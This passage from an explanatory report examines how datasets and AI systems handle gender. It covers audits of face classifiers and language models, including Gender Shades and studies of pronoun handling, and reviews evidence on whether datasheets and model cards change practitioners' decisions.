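The objection is stronger for consent. MegaFace, a University of Washington dataset, contains 4.7 million pictures of roughly 627,000 people, taken from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Asking all of them would be a huge job, and sampling can't replace a person's permission. The makers can still record in one sentence that they didn't ask. Size can't excuse the HRT database, because its makers had only 38 people to write to.

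### Trade secrets

Companies have real reasons for keeping provenance private. Gebru and colleagues concede that a datasheet could expose its makers to legal risk or reveal proprietary information. A company that lists its sources may help competitors copy it and copyright owners sue it. Vendors also withhold information from their own customers. One interviewee thought the data workers on a project had been paid fairly, but couldn't get exact figures because the vendor treated them as confidential.

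These are reasons not to publish a record, but a company can still write an honest diary and show it to an outside auditor under a confidentiality agreement. It can also publish the parts most relevant to gender at little commercial cost. For example, a competitor would learn almost nothing about how to build a better model from seeing how many pages mentioning trans people the company had before and after filtering.

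Outsiders can't force a private company to produce its records. Keyes and Austin learned what had happened at Wilmington because a state law gave them access to a public university's emails, and even then the makers mostly ignored their questions. If a company refuses to show its records, researchers can still test the finished system.

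## Quantitative audits of how systems treat gender

Auditors may need only a customer account to test commercial software from outside. But they still have to decide which group each person belongs to and which outputs count as correct. Dataset makers face the same choices about gender, and these choices affect what an audit finds.

### Gender Shades

In 2017, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ each offered software that classified a picture of a face as "male" or "female". None of them documented how accurate it was on the usual tests. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested all three products in April and May 2017, using five steps that most later audits share.

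Earlier tests mostly compared women with men, but Buolamwini and Gebru also divided people by skin type, using a six-point scale from dermatology. They counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, which made four groups when combined with gender. They chose skin type over race because people in one racial category can look very different, and because racial categories vary between countries.

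Buolamwini and Gebru then built their own test set, because darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of one existing collection of faces and 7.4% of another. They gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament. Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the result, or about 270 people. An auditor needs a group this large because error rates measured on small groups are imprecise. If software gets 10 people out of 100 wrong, its true error rate could plausibly be about 6% to 17%, compared with about 3% to 30% if it gets 2 out of 20 wrong.

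The third step was to establish the correct labels. Three annotators, including the authors, labeled each politician's skin type and gender, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. The gender labels were based on name, title and appearance, with "female" and "male" meaning people "perceived as women or men". The paper describes the companies' two categories as a "reductionist view of gender" that does not address transgender identities. The companies' documentation didn't explain whether the software was supposed to detect gender identity or sex, so outsiders couldn't be sure what the companies would count as an error.

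Buolamwini and Gebru then calculated the share of each group that the software got wrong.

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

(Readers who look up the full results should know that the paper swaps two measures. The true positive rates are in the rows labelled "PPV", and the rows labelled "TPR" show how often the software was right when it gave a particular answer.)

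The last step is to compare the groups and look for other explanations. Microsoft's software was 93.7% accurate overall, but about 56 of its 80 or so errors were on darker-skinned women. Poor photographs might have caused this, since the African portraits tended to be of lower quality than the European ones. So Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South African politicians, whose portraits were sharp and consistent. Among them, the software misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and no one else.

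This makes photo quality an unlikely explanation for most of the gap, but it doesn't prove that skin colour is the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go along with face shapes, or ways of presenting as a woman or man, that were rare in the training data. They couldn't check, because the companies hadn't described that data.

### Seven hashtags on Instagram

*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) is an audit that used the gender labels people gave themselves as the correct answers. The team collected 2,450 public Instagram photos that users had tagged with a gender, 350 for each of seven hashtags. Seven queer, trans or non-binary contacts had suggested possible terms, and the team dropped ambiguous ones such as "queer". It kept only photos with a single, clear, mostly visible face.

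The team ran the photos through gender classifiers from four companies. "Male" was the correct answer for #man and #transman, and "female" for #woman and #transwoman. The classifiers had no correct answer available for #agender, #genderqueer and #nonbinary, so the true positive rate for those was necessarily 0%.

| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
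| #woman | 99.4% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| #man | 95.4% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | 90.6% | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% |
| #transman | 61.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With 350 photos per hashtag, chance could move these figures by about five points at most, far too little to explain the low rates for trans men. But the groups overlap, because many posts had several hashtags and some of the people using #man were probably trans. Users who tag a selfie #transman may also differ from other trans men. Some will be early in their transition, while many trans men never mention being trans in a post. The 70.5% figure is therefore good evidence that the software often misclassifies trans men, but it isn't a good estimate of the error rate for trans men in general.

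Scheuerman and colleagues think the companies' training data probably left out trans people, or at least those whose appearance didn't fit conventional expectations. That is plausible, but they couldn't see the data.

Clarifai could have objected to the scoring, because it called its output "gender appearance" and returned "masculine" or "feminine". By that description, "feminine" is not an error for a trans man whom strangers take for a woman. All four companies would probably have done better on trans people if the auditors had used strangers' judgments as the correct answers, because strangers and software both go by appearance. The right standard depends on the use. For example, a shop's system that greets customers as "sir" or "madam" should match what customers call themselves.

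A developer who uses only a system's top answer also won't know when the scores were nearly tied. Clarifai's software, for example, gave one picture of a young woman a score of 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male.

The team didn't keep usernames, deleted the photos afterwards and avoided services such as Face++ that reserve the right to reuse images. These are better protections than people in the HRT database had, but they mean nobody can repeat the audit on the same pictures.

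### How the groups determine the headline

Suppose a journalist wants one number for how well these four products work. The unweighted average over #woman and #man is

(98.3 + 97.6) / 2 ≈ 98%

Adding the two trans hashtags gives

(98.3 + 97.6 + 87.3 + 70.5) / 4 ≈ 88%

and including all seven gives

(98.3 + 97.6 + 87.3 + 70.5 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 7 ≈ 51%

An auditor who considered only the first two groups would call the software excellent, but one who considered all seven would say the same software fails about half the time.

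A company could point out that the 51% is calculated as if agender people were a seventh of the population. In an invented crowd of 1,000 people, there might be 490 women and 490 men who aren't trans, 5 trans women, 5 trans men and 10 non-binary people. If the hashtag rates held for them, the software would classify 97% of them correctly. But it would misclassify all 10 non-binary people and about 2 of the 10 trans women and men, which can't be seen from the overall figure.

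Combining groups can also mislead. If the auditors had combined the #transman photos with #man and the #transwoman photos with #woman, they would have found true positive rates of 84% for men and 93% for women. A reader might conclude that the software is worse at classifying men in general, when almost all of the difference comes from trans men.

No choice of weights fixes this, so auditors should publish the rate for every group, and readers should be suspicious of any audit that reports only an average. Auditors should also separate the zeros from the other figures. The 70.5% is a measured rate that might improve with better training, whereas the 0% follows from the list of permitted answers and could have been determined without collecting 1,050 photos.

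### What error rates miss

Image recognition software can be biased even when its labels are correct, because it returns only some of the labels that are true of a picture. In *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020) studied services that describe a picture with a few labels. They used official portraits of members of the US Congress and pictures that the same politicians had posted on Twitter, and paid crowdworkers to check the labels from Google's service. Images of women received three times as many labels about physical appearance as images of men, and many of these labels were correct.

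Schwemmer and colleagues propose a standard that covers such cases. Among pictures with the same content, the software should return a label equally often for women and men. For suits, that means

P("suit" returned | woman wearing a suit) = P("suit" returned | man wearing a suit)

Software that labels a man in a suit "suit" and a woman in a suit "smile" fails this test, even if both labels are true.

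The results of auditing a system on one task may also be poor evidence of how it performs on another. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on pictures of 80 celebrities. Microsoft's accuracy differed between the best and worst of four groups, defined by gender and skin type, by 0.25 percentage points for classifying gender and 29.47 points for guessing age. Darker-skinned women had the worst results on both tasks. A public audit had already covered Microsoft's gender classifier but not its age classifier.

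### Pronouns, illnesses and imaginary writers

Language models produce text, so there is often no single correct answer to compare it with. Auditors usually change a gendered word in a prompt, keep the rest the same and compare the outputs. They then have to decide what a fair model would do.

In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) combined seven tests of 22 models into one score. They used "he", "she", "they" and eight sets of less common pronouns, called neopronouns, such as "xe" and "ze".

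| Test | What the auditors gave the models | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun recognition | The start of a text that uses one set of pronouns | Continuing with the right pronouns equally often for every set |
| Sentiment | The same opening with each set of pronouns | Continuations that are equally positive or negative |
| Toxicity | The same openings | Continuations that are equally toxic or harmless |
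| Similarity | The same openings | Continuations with similar meanings |
| Stereotypes | Openings such as "My friend likes running" | Using the different pronouns equally often |
| Occupations | "My friend is a doctor" and 79 other jobs | Using the different pronouns equally often |
| Mathematics | 100 word problems, each in 11 versions | Equal accuracy for every set |

GPT-4o, Claude 3 and DeepSeek V3 were among the best overall, and GPT-2 was among the worst. On average, Claude 4 continued with the right pronouns 75% of the time and GPT-2 did so 22% of the time. The stronger models solved mathematics problems about equally well whichever pronouns the problems used. In the occupation test, Claude 4 chose "she" 72% of the time, "he" 26% and "they" 2%. No model produced a neopronoun in the stereotype or occupation tests, where the prompts didn't specify a gender.

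The formula behind two of the tests has a flaw. To score pronoun recognition and mathematics, Shan and colleagues calculate

score = 1 / (1 + σ/μ)

where μ is the model's average accuracy over the 11 sets and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much accuracy varies between them. Take a model that always gets "he", "she" and "they" right and gets the eight neopronouns right half the time. Its score is 0.74. A model that gets every set right only 20% of the time has no variation at all and scores a perfect 1, although it is worse for everybody. Shan and colleagues also publish the accuracy figures, which are more useful than the score.

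The stereotype and occupation tests use an odd idea of fairness, in which a model gets full marks only if it calls an unknown friend "thon" or "xe" as often as "she". Shan and colleagues exclude "they" from these two scores because models use it so often that it would skew the results. But "they" is arguably the best word for a friend whose gender nobody has mentioned, and a model that always used it would leave nothing to score. The audit is therefore itself based on an assumption that all the other pronouns should be equally common. The paper does publish the formula, so readers can reject this assumption and still use the data.

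Hafner and colleagues scored 16 language models on how closely they tie gender to the body, and found that larger models do so more. A score above zero means that a model favours endings that fit the usual pattern, as in "The person who has testosterone is a man", over ones that don't. Scores ranged from 0.42 for the smallest model, with about 60 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), to 3.22 for one with 46.7 billion.

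The auditors also gave the models openings such as "The person who is nonbinary has" and calculated the probability that each of 110 illnesses would come next. Because some illnesses are mentioned more often than others, they compared each result with the probability of the same illness after "The person who is a man has". In the models they tested, words such as "transgender" and "nonbinary" raised the probability of mental illnesses relative to physical ones. "A woman" had the same effect in GPT-2 and RoBERTa, but not in T5, Llama or Mixtral. If the auditors had compared only women with men, they would have found no such effect in those three models.

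The illness result may partly reflect real rates, because trans people do report more depression and anxiety than other people, and Hafner and colleagues did not compare the models' associations with medical data. They do show that some of the pattern is spurious, since Mixtral also gave parasitic worms a lower probability for trans and gender-diverse people. The probabilities also don't establish that patients are harmed. To show harm, an auditor would have to give a medical chatbot the same symptoms for different patients and compare its advice.

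*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) is more up to date. Edoardo Bolzoni and Valerio Capraro asked ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026 to imagine the young writer of a phrase. They used 20 pairs of phrases, such as one about a doll and one about a Superman figure, and asked about each phrase ten times. Three of the pairs were controls that stated the writer's gender. In the table, 0 means a model always gave the stereotypical answer and 1 means it always gave the opposite one.

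| Model | Feminine phrases | Masculine phrases | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.28 | Yes |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.16 | 0.39 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.01 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.32 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.25 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.16 | 0.20 | No |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.08 | 0.09 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | No |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.16 | 0.14 | No |
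| Claude Fable 5 | 0.12 | 0.12 | No |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 went against the stereotype more often for masculine phrases, for example by imagining a girl with a Superman figure. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen did so more often for feminine phrases. The Claude Sonnet result is shaky because it is no longer significant when the control phrases are excluded.

GPT-5.5 followed the stereotype about nine times in ten for both kinds of phrase. It stereotyped girls and boys equally, which the audit's main comparison doesn't count as bias, so a "No" in the last column doesn't mean a model is unbiased.

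In a second test, Bolzoni and Capraro asked the same models whether it would be acceptable to abuse or torture a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The models answered each version 50 times on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). GPT-5.5's average for abuse was 1.04 when the victim was a woman and 6.10 when the victim was a man. Llama 4 Scout and Copilot always answered 1 and DeepSeek always answered 7, so none of the three showed a gender difference. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 16 of the 50 questions about abusing a woman and none about a man, a difference that an audit of the answers alone would miss.

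Across the two tests, eight of the ten models showed a significant difference. The direction of the difference varies so much between models that an audit of one company's model is a poor guide to another's. The results come from one language and one set of prompts, and Bolzoni and Capraro mention other research in which small, irrelevant changes to a prompt weakened or removed such biases.

### Whether audits entrench the categories they test

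To audit a gender classifier, an auditor has to score its answers of "male" and "female", even if critics object to those categories. *Gender Shades* did this openly, but caveats tend to get lost. Buolamwini and Gebru call the categories reductionist in the body of the paper, while their abstract, which far more people will read, gives the error rates of 34.7% and 0.8% without that caveat.

The more serious objection is that an audit can make a harmful product look respectable. A company could close the accuracy gap between darker-skinned women and everyone else, and the public might then think the product is fair. The product would still misclassify every non-binary person. It would also still assign people a gender without asking them, which trans and gender non-conforming people regard as a harm in itself, according to *Much Ado About Gender* (2023).

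Raji and colleagues, including Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who wrote *Gender Shades*, take this objection seriously. They argue that gender classification can do harm even when it is correct, for example by promoting stereotypes, and that auditors should be careful not to normalise such tasks. They also report that several US policy proposals would have made approval of face software conditional on the results of audits such as *Gender Shades*. A product could meet such a condition by classifying all 1,270 politicians in the *Gender Shades* benchmark correctly, and the regulator would still not know how it treats trans people.

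However, companies were selling gender classifiers before anyone audited them, and refusing to test them wouldn't have taken them off the market. The objection to auditing them is strongest where even a perfect classifier would do harm, such as when it controls access to a bathroom. It is weaker where people already depend on a product and its errors mostly affect one group. Nobody has shown that audits made gender classification more widespread, and that would be hard to show.

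Auditors can reduce the problem by comparing a system's output with how people describe themselves, as Scheuerman and colleagues did with hashtags. This reveals errors that labels based on appearance would hide. The two categories remain, since the team still had to count #transman as "male" to score the software. The method also requires finding enough people from small groups, and a collection of trans people's faces can endanger them. Tests of language models can avoid collecting data about anybody, because an auditor can write the pronoun "xe" into an invented text and check whether the model keeps using it.

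Audits can also report results that they can't score as right or wrong. In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) had 1,060 Americans chat with language models instructed to come across as anything from "very masculine" to "very feminine". After each of five chats, people rated the model's gender on a seven-point scale from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine). When the instruction was "neither masculine nor feminine", the average rating was 2.73, slightly on the masculine side of the midpoint.

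Only 19 participants were non-binary, genderfluid or agender. They could have given at most 95 ratings, or about 14 for each level of the scale, so an average would have been mostly noise. Fadaei and colleagues reported the number of people, chose not to plot their ratings beside those of women and men, and described their written comments instead. This was better than leaving them out of the chart without explanation, though it was less simple. One non-binary participant gave a rating but added that it ignored non-binary people, which is a fair criticism of a scale that runs from masculine to feminine.

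The most radical response is to audit whether a system should classify gender at all. Scheuerman and colleagues urge designers to consider dropping the feature, pointing out that a cosmetics advertiser would do better to look for make-up. An auditor can test this kind of claim numerically. Suppose that 300 of the 500 women in a crowd wear make-up, along with 10 of the 500 men. A perfect gender classifier would show the advert to 500 people, of whom 60% wear make-up. A mediocre make-up detector, which finds 90% of the wearers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, would show it to about 314 people, of whom 89% wear make-up. It would miss 31 wearers instead of 10, but most advertisers would accept that.

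Other questions about whether a task should exist don't have numerical answers, and an auditor needs to know why the company wanted information about gender. Raji and colleagues want audits to cover how a company builds and tests its product, and suggest that auditors could require datasheets and model cards. They cite studies of tax audits in Australia and Malaysia, where companies paid more tax after auditors examined their procedures as well as their accounts. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because a researcher with a customer account lacks a tax authority's power to demand a company's papers.

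## Whether documentation changes what practitioners decide

The person filling in a datasheet may notice a problem while answering the questions, or a later reader may notice one in the answers. Either way, the datasheet changes a decision only if whoever notices the problem acts on it. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed forms of documentation and 22 empirical studies, and found little evidence that directly linked documentation to better outcomes. For 26 of the 37 forms, the only test they list is a demonstration that somebody could fill in the form.

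Researchers know a fair amount about how often people write these documents, less about whether anyone reads them, and very little about whether writers or readers then do anything differently.

### Whether people write it

Hugging Face, a website where developers share datasets and models, gives each dataset a documentation page, called a dataset card, and suggests five sections for it. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that 1,925 of the site's 6,758 datasets (28%) had a card with any content in July 2022. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found 7,433 cards for 24,065 datasets (31%) in March 2023.

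These figures are now old, but the pattern in them is still useful. Among the 7,433 cards, 86.0% of those for the 100 most downloaded datasets had all five sections, compared with 7.9% of those for datasets that nobody had downloaded. Datasets with cards also accounted for 95% of all downloads. This doesn't show that a good card makes a dataset popular. Makers may document widely used datasets more carefully, and a laboratory with the resources to write a good card can probably build a good dataset too.

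A complete dataset card can still contain very little about people. In the cards for the top 100 datasets, the section on social impact, biases and limitations took up 2.1% of the text. Yang and colleagues quote one card's useful warning that women are fewer than half of the speakers in most of its languages, but the warning doesn't include who decided which speakers were women.

Newer figures cover models rather than datasets. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) found cards for 993 of the 1,000 most popular models in a list of about 944,000 on Hugging Face. Only 231 of the 926 cards in English had at least 1,000 words of description. The sample doesn't show how many of the other 943,000 or so models have cards.

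*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten model cards with published guidelines on AI ethics. All ten cards described the data, the training process or the results, and six assessed the risks of using the model, but they mostly neglected fairness. The sample is tiny, but earlier studies had praised five of the cards, so it probably makes the average card look better than it is.

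Interviews help explain what people leave out of documentation. In the summer of 2020, Heger, Marquis and colleagues asked 14 practitioners at a large technology company to answer the datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently worked with, and interviewed each person before and after (*Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, 2022). They gave the practitioners an example to follow, the datasheet for a collection of texts designed to include people of many genders.

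Even with that example in front of them, the practitioners did not connect the questions with responsible AI. They thought more about whether they had permission to use a dataset than about whether they should. When they couldn't answer a question, they typically didn't ask for help. Several thought that code was the best documentation, and one said that "the script should capture everything". But a script wouldn't show why a gender column can hold two values.

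Heger and colleagues warn against treating the exercise as a test of datasheets, because they gave participants all the questions at once, in a 15-page Word document, without the advice on when to answer each part. It is also a poor test of whether people question gender categories, because several participants chose datasets of business metrics or event logs, which may not have had any. It does show that competent people can work through a list of questions about ethics without treating them as ethical questions.

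One of the four teams had already started keeping its own records of where data came from, after somebody built a model on a dataset of unknown origin and the lack of documentation made the data useless. A doubtful gender category, by contrast, seldom causes problems for the people who build the dataset, so they have less reason to document it unless someone else insists. Winecoff and Bogen similarly report that organisations rarely give documentation priority unless a regulation or a client requires it.

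### Whether anybody reads it

A download doesn't show that anyone read the card. According to Winecoff and Bogen, many practitioners skim a document and then arrange to talk to whoever built the system. This makes sense within a company, where a short conversation may reveal more about a label than a page of text. But when the dataset or model comes from another organisation, there may be nobody to ask.

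The best evidence on whether practitioners read documentation is more encouraging. It comes from an experiment in Boyd (2020), *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, that also tested whether readers notice ethical problems. Boyd gave 11 engineers a datasheet without telling them to read it, and ten opened it and read at least part. Three complained about its length and went to look at something else, but came back when they had questions about the data. However, the engineers knew that a researcher was watching their screens, and they had only a few files to look at.

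### A jewellery chain with hidden cameras

In July 2020, Boyd recruited 23 machine learning engineers with an average of three and a half years' experience, eight of them students. Each planned a project for an imaginary chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted hidden cameras at eye level that would first detect customers' faces, later recognise repeat offenders, and perhaps one day pick out "suspicious behavior".

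Every engineer received this brief and a folder of 171 photographs of faces. Boyd described the photographs as a random sample of a larger dataset, but had selected them so that 71% appeared to show men and 89% appeared to show white people. Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also received the datasheet. All 23 had about 25 minutes to decide whether and how to use the data, and they thought aloud as they worked.

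Boyd did not tell the participants that the study was about ethics. The interviews that followed began with neutral topics such as next steps, moved on to what the data would not be useful for, and ended with a direct question about ethical or legal issues. This order let Boyd distinguish people who raised an issue unprompted from those who did so only when asked.

| When the engineer first raised an ethical issue | With datasheet (11 people) | Without datasheet (12 people) |
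|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The engineer who never raised an issue was the one who had a datasheet but didn't open it.

A difference of 64% against 33% would matter a great deal if it were real, but the groups are so small that the result only weakly favours datasheets. Boyd gives no significance test. Fisher's exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.22, which means that if datasheets made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this unusual in about 22% of such experiments. An experimenter would need about 42 engineers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

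The gap is smaller for the problem that Boyd built into the pictures. Five of the 11 engineers with a datasheet mentioned biased training data while they worked, compared with four of the 12 without one. (Boyd's table and text disagree slightly on how many people mentioned it overall, so these counts may be off by one or two.) But the datasheet disclosed this problem, warning that the dataset might not represent the population in skin colour, age and gender, and advising users to check how well a system worked for people with dark skin, older adults and women. So some of the engineers who had the datasheet may have been repeating its warning.

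That would still be useful, since one purpose of a datasheet is to pass on warnings. Some engineers did more than repeat the warning, though. Four of the seven who spoke up unprompted first did so while reading the datasheet. Two of these were worried about consent. The other two raised bias while reading how the makers had collected and sampled the pictures. The datasheet named the photo-sharing site Photobucket as the source, and one of these two reasoned that "whatever the demographics are for Photobucket, that's what I can expect in here". This fits Bender and Friedman's view that plain facts about a dataset can lead people to think about its effects.

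One engineer at first joked that much of the document was irrelevant to the task, but an honest one-word answer affected them more than several paragraphs of detail. When they reached the question about whether anyone had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it, which was answered "No", they said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable."

The other engineer thought that having a datasheet at all might mean that "some of the concerns about the data use have obviously been aired". This engineer still read it critically, and spent longer thinking about ethical problems than anyone else in the study. A less careful reader might have felt reassured and read no further. For that reader, a datasheet containing the line "Gender: male/female" could make the category look as if an expert had already approved it.

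Boyd also suggests that both groups may have noticed problems equally often, and that the datasheet only made them seem relevant enough to mention. Everyone in the group without a datasheet raised an issue once asked. A manager who asks "Do you see any ethical problems here?" might therefore get much of the benefit with less paperwork, though the benefit could fade if people start answering "no" out of habit.

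We can learn very little about gender categories from the experiment, because it tested whether engineers notice that a group is under-represented. According to the datasheet, the pictures had no labels and the dataset did not identify subpopulations, so the engineers had no gender labels to question. Boyd counted men and women by appearance, noted that such counts do not capture how people understand themselves, and later told every engineer that there were "a lot more men than women". Boyd lists seven kinds of issue that the engineers raised, such as privacy and the danger of false accusations, but none concerns how people decide who is a woman. An engineer could have fixed the imbalance by adding thousands of pictures of people who look like women without changing any of the original dataset's assumptions about gender.

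### Whether people act on what they notice

In Boyd's study, four of the 11 engineers with datasheets considered replacing the dataset, mostly when interviewed, compared with none of the 12 without datasheets. That looks like the strongest result in the experiment (Fisher's exact test, p-value of about 0.04).

However, it is one of many actions that Boyd recorded, and it's easy to find a striking difference among enough of them. An engineer without a datasheet considered stopping the whole project, which is a more drastic response to the same worries. Counting that person raises the p-value to about 0.15. Ethical concerns also weren't the only reason for replacing the data. One of the four wanted pictures from the shops' own cameras, which would be better training data regardless of fairness concerns.

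Most engineers suggested what to do about the imbalance only after the interviewer had pointed it out, and their suggestions varied widely. Eight would have collected more data. Two considered darkening photographs of light-skinned people, but one dropped the idea after realising that facial features differ too. They also disagreed about the right balance. Some wanted the data to match the shops' customers, some wanted it to match the US population, and others wanted equal numbers from each group. Winecoff and Bogen conclude from the study that engineers in both groups struggled to turn their concerns into concrete plans. That seems right, although 25 minutes may have been too short to make such plans.

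A much larger body of evidence shows people noticing an assumption about gender and keeping it. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* covers 189 papers, of which 151 studied gender bias and 138 of those treated gender as binary. In 114 of the 138, researchers acknowledged this limitation but still used only two genders, often explaining that existing datasets had no labels for others.

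Disclosing the assumption did not lead to a redesign here, which rules out the simplest argument for documentation, that people who notice an assumption will go on to change it. The face databases that best explained their gender categories also kept to two categories. Disclosure could still be useful.

The review has no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the 189 papers would have been different if the researchers had never had to consider the limitations of their work. Thirteen of the 151 papers went beyond two genders, and considering limitations may have led some of those researchers to change their design. Their papers would then not be counted among the 138 that did not go beyond two genders.

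Disclosure can also help people other than its writer. Suppose a company wants a translation system that handles non-binary people correctly. If it reads that a method has worked only on text about women and men, it knows it needs to run its own tests. Without that disclosure, an engineer might assume that a low bias score covers everybody.

A researcher who compares methods on an existing benchmark can't add a category without redoing the labels and losing the comparison with earlier results. The people who built the benchmark could have added it far more easily. If 114 papers attribute the same limitation to the available data, the next person who builds a dataset can learn what to fix. Each paper's statement of the limitation would be more useful if it named the dataset responsible and the labels the researchers would have wanted.

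The gap between finding a problem and changing a product extends beyond gender categories. Of the 189 papers, 163 offered a new way to measure or reduce bias, but only 20 explained how to use their findings in real systems. Companies have sometimes changed products under outside pressure after a public audit.

### After the data exists

Timing may explain some of this inaction. Suppose a company has paid each of three contractors five cents per face to label 10,000 faces "male" or "female". Adding an "unsure" option before the work started would have cost nothing, but adding it afterwards means paying another $1,500 to have the faces relabeled. If the company didn't keep contact details for the people in the pictures, it can no longer ask them their gender either. A team that questions its categories at this point will be tempted to describe the problem in a paragraph about limitations and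 leave the data unchanged.

*Data Cards* (2022) describes a documentation form that Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson developed with 12 teams at Google, which used it to write 22 cards. The paper details two cases involving datasets with gender labels. In both, the team started the card after creating the data.

In one case, annotators had marked the perceived gender and age of people in 30,000 images, and internal reviewers recommended writing a data card. The card showed that nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown", and the reviewers couldn't tell whether this was acceptable. Many of the people turned out to be very small in the picture, which made their age hard to judge, so the team added a section and some charts to the card. This made the dataset easier to understand, but Pushkarna and colleagues don't report any change to the labels.

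The other case is the most direct evidence that documentation can affect a decision about gender. A team noticed that some translation models inferred people's gender from their names, and built a dataset of Wikipedia biographies from many countries. The team spent about 20 hours on the card documenting the dataset. During that work, experts pointed out that gender was hard to establish from the biographies. The team decided to define perceived gender by the gendered words in the text, with the labels "masculine" and "feminine", plus "neutral" for biographies of groups. Working on the card also led the team to rethink other design decisions, which delayed the project.

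The documentation gave the team a definition it hadn't had before, and a good one, because it tells users exactly what the label is based on. But it didn't change who could be in the categories, and the team also used the card to justify leaving out non-binary people.

Winecoff and Bogen overstate the evidence when they cite the Data Cards work and write that documentation "has been shown" to help teams reflect together on concepts such as gender. Pushkarna and colleagues helped to write the cards whose benefits they describe, had no comparison group, and call their own evidence anecdotal. The card prompted a conversation with someone who knew the subject, and that conversation seems to have changed the definition, so the experts may also have mattered more than the form. Miceli and colleagues would probably see this as support for their view that people need others to help them question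 what they find obvious.

The form fills one gap in the datasheet. Pushkarna and colleagues suggest asking about a sensitive attribute, such as gender, in three stages. The first question is whether the dataset contains it, the second is whether the makers collected it deliberately, and the third is why they included it. Teams found questions like the last one hardest to answer, because they had to put into words things they had never needed to say. These questions also helped them most in judging risks and finding ways to improve the data.

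However, teams often worked around the form by copying a finished card for a similar dataset and editing it, which spread any errors from one card to the next. They also wrote "N/A" when they were unsure of an answer. A copied entry on gender would reproduce the earlier card's categories and the reasoning behind them.

Hopkins, Hohman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Designing Data* that documentation usually arrives when a dataset is released, too late to shape it, so they try to move the thinking to the start. They interviewed 24 people at a large technology company about collecting data, one of whom asked, "how do we know who and what is missing?" They then built a dashboard where a team answers questions about its own backgrounds and possible biases, and states in advance the shares of different groups it expects in the data. As data comes in, the dashboard overlays the actual shares on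 the expected ones.

A team might write down that it expects half of its volunteers to be women and 2% to be non-binary. If the first 500 volunteers include 120 women and no non-binary people, the team can change how it recruits the next 5,000. To write down expected shares, the team must first choose its gender categories, while they are still easy to change.

Hopkins and colleagues tested the approach by collecting data from phones' motion sensors to work out how people hold a phone while typing. Models trained on more diverse data performed better across combined groups, such as women of a particular age. This supports collecting diverse data, but it doesn't show that the questions at the start caused anyone to collect it, because no other team did the same task without the dashboard. A team that expects "50% women, 50% men" can also meet that target exactly without considering anyone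 else. The dashboard checks the data against the team's expectations, so it needs a separate question about whether the categories are right.

### Documentation that nobody has to write

Practitioners have wanted to automate documentation for years, largely because it is a burden. Language models now make this possible. Toma and colleagues built a system that reads the files in a model's repository and any associated paper, then drafts a complete model card. They tested it on 48 models that already had long cards written by people.

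The drafts were close in meaning to the originals, with an average similarity of about 0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical. Twenty-six of the 48 were entirely correct, and the others typically had a mistake in one section. Some mistakes were speculation that the files didn't support. The drafts differed most from the originals in sections that needed interpretation, such as caveats and recommendations. Their quality also depended heavily on whether the system had a paper to use. These were popular models with unusually thorough documentation, so the system would probably do worse on an obscure one.

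With this method, a program can supply much of what readers need to know about gender labels, including the permitted values, the number of people under each and the annotators' instructions, but it can't recover a reason that nobody wrote down. If the files for the Sofia project contained only the client's instruction to record "male or female", an accurate draft would leave the reason blank. The program might instead write that the labels "support fairness testing", which sounds plausible but may be false. That guess would be worse than a blank because readers would take it for the client's own reason.

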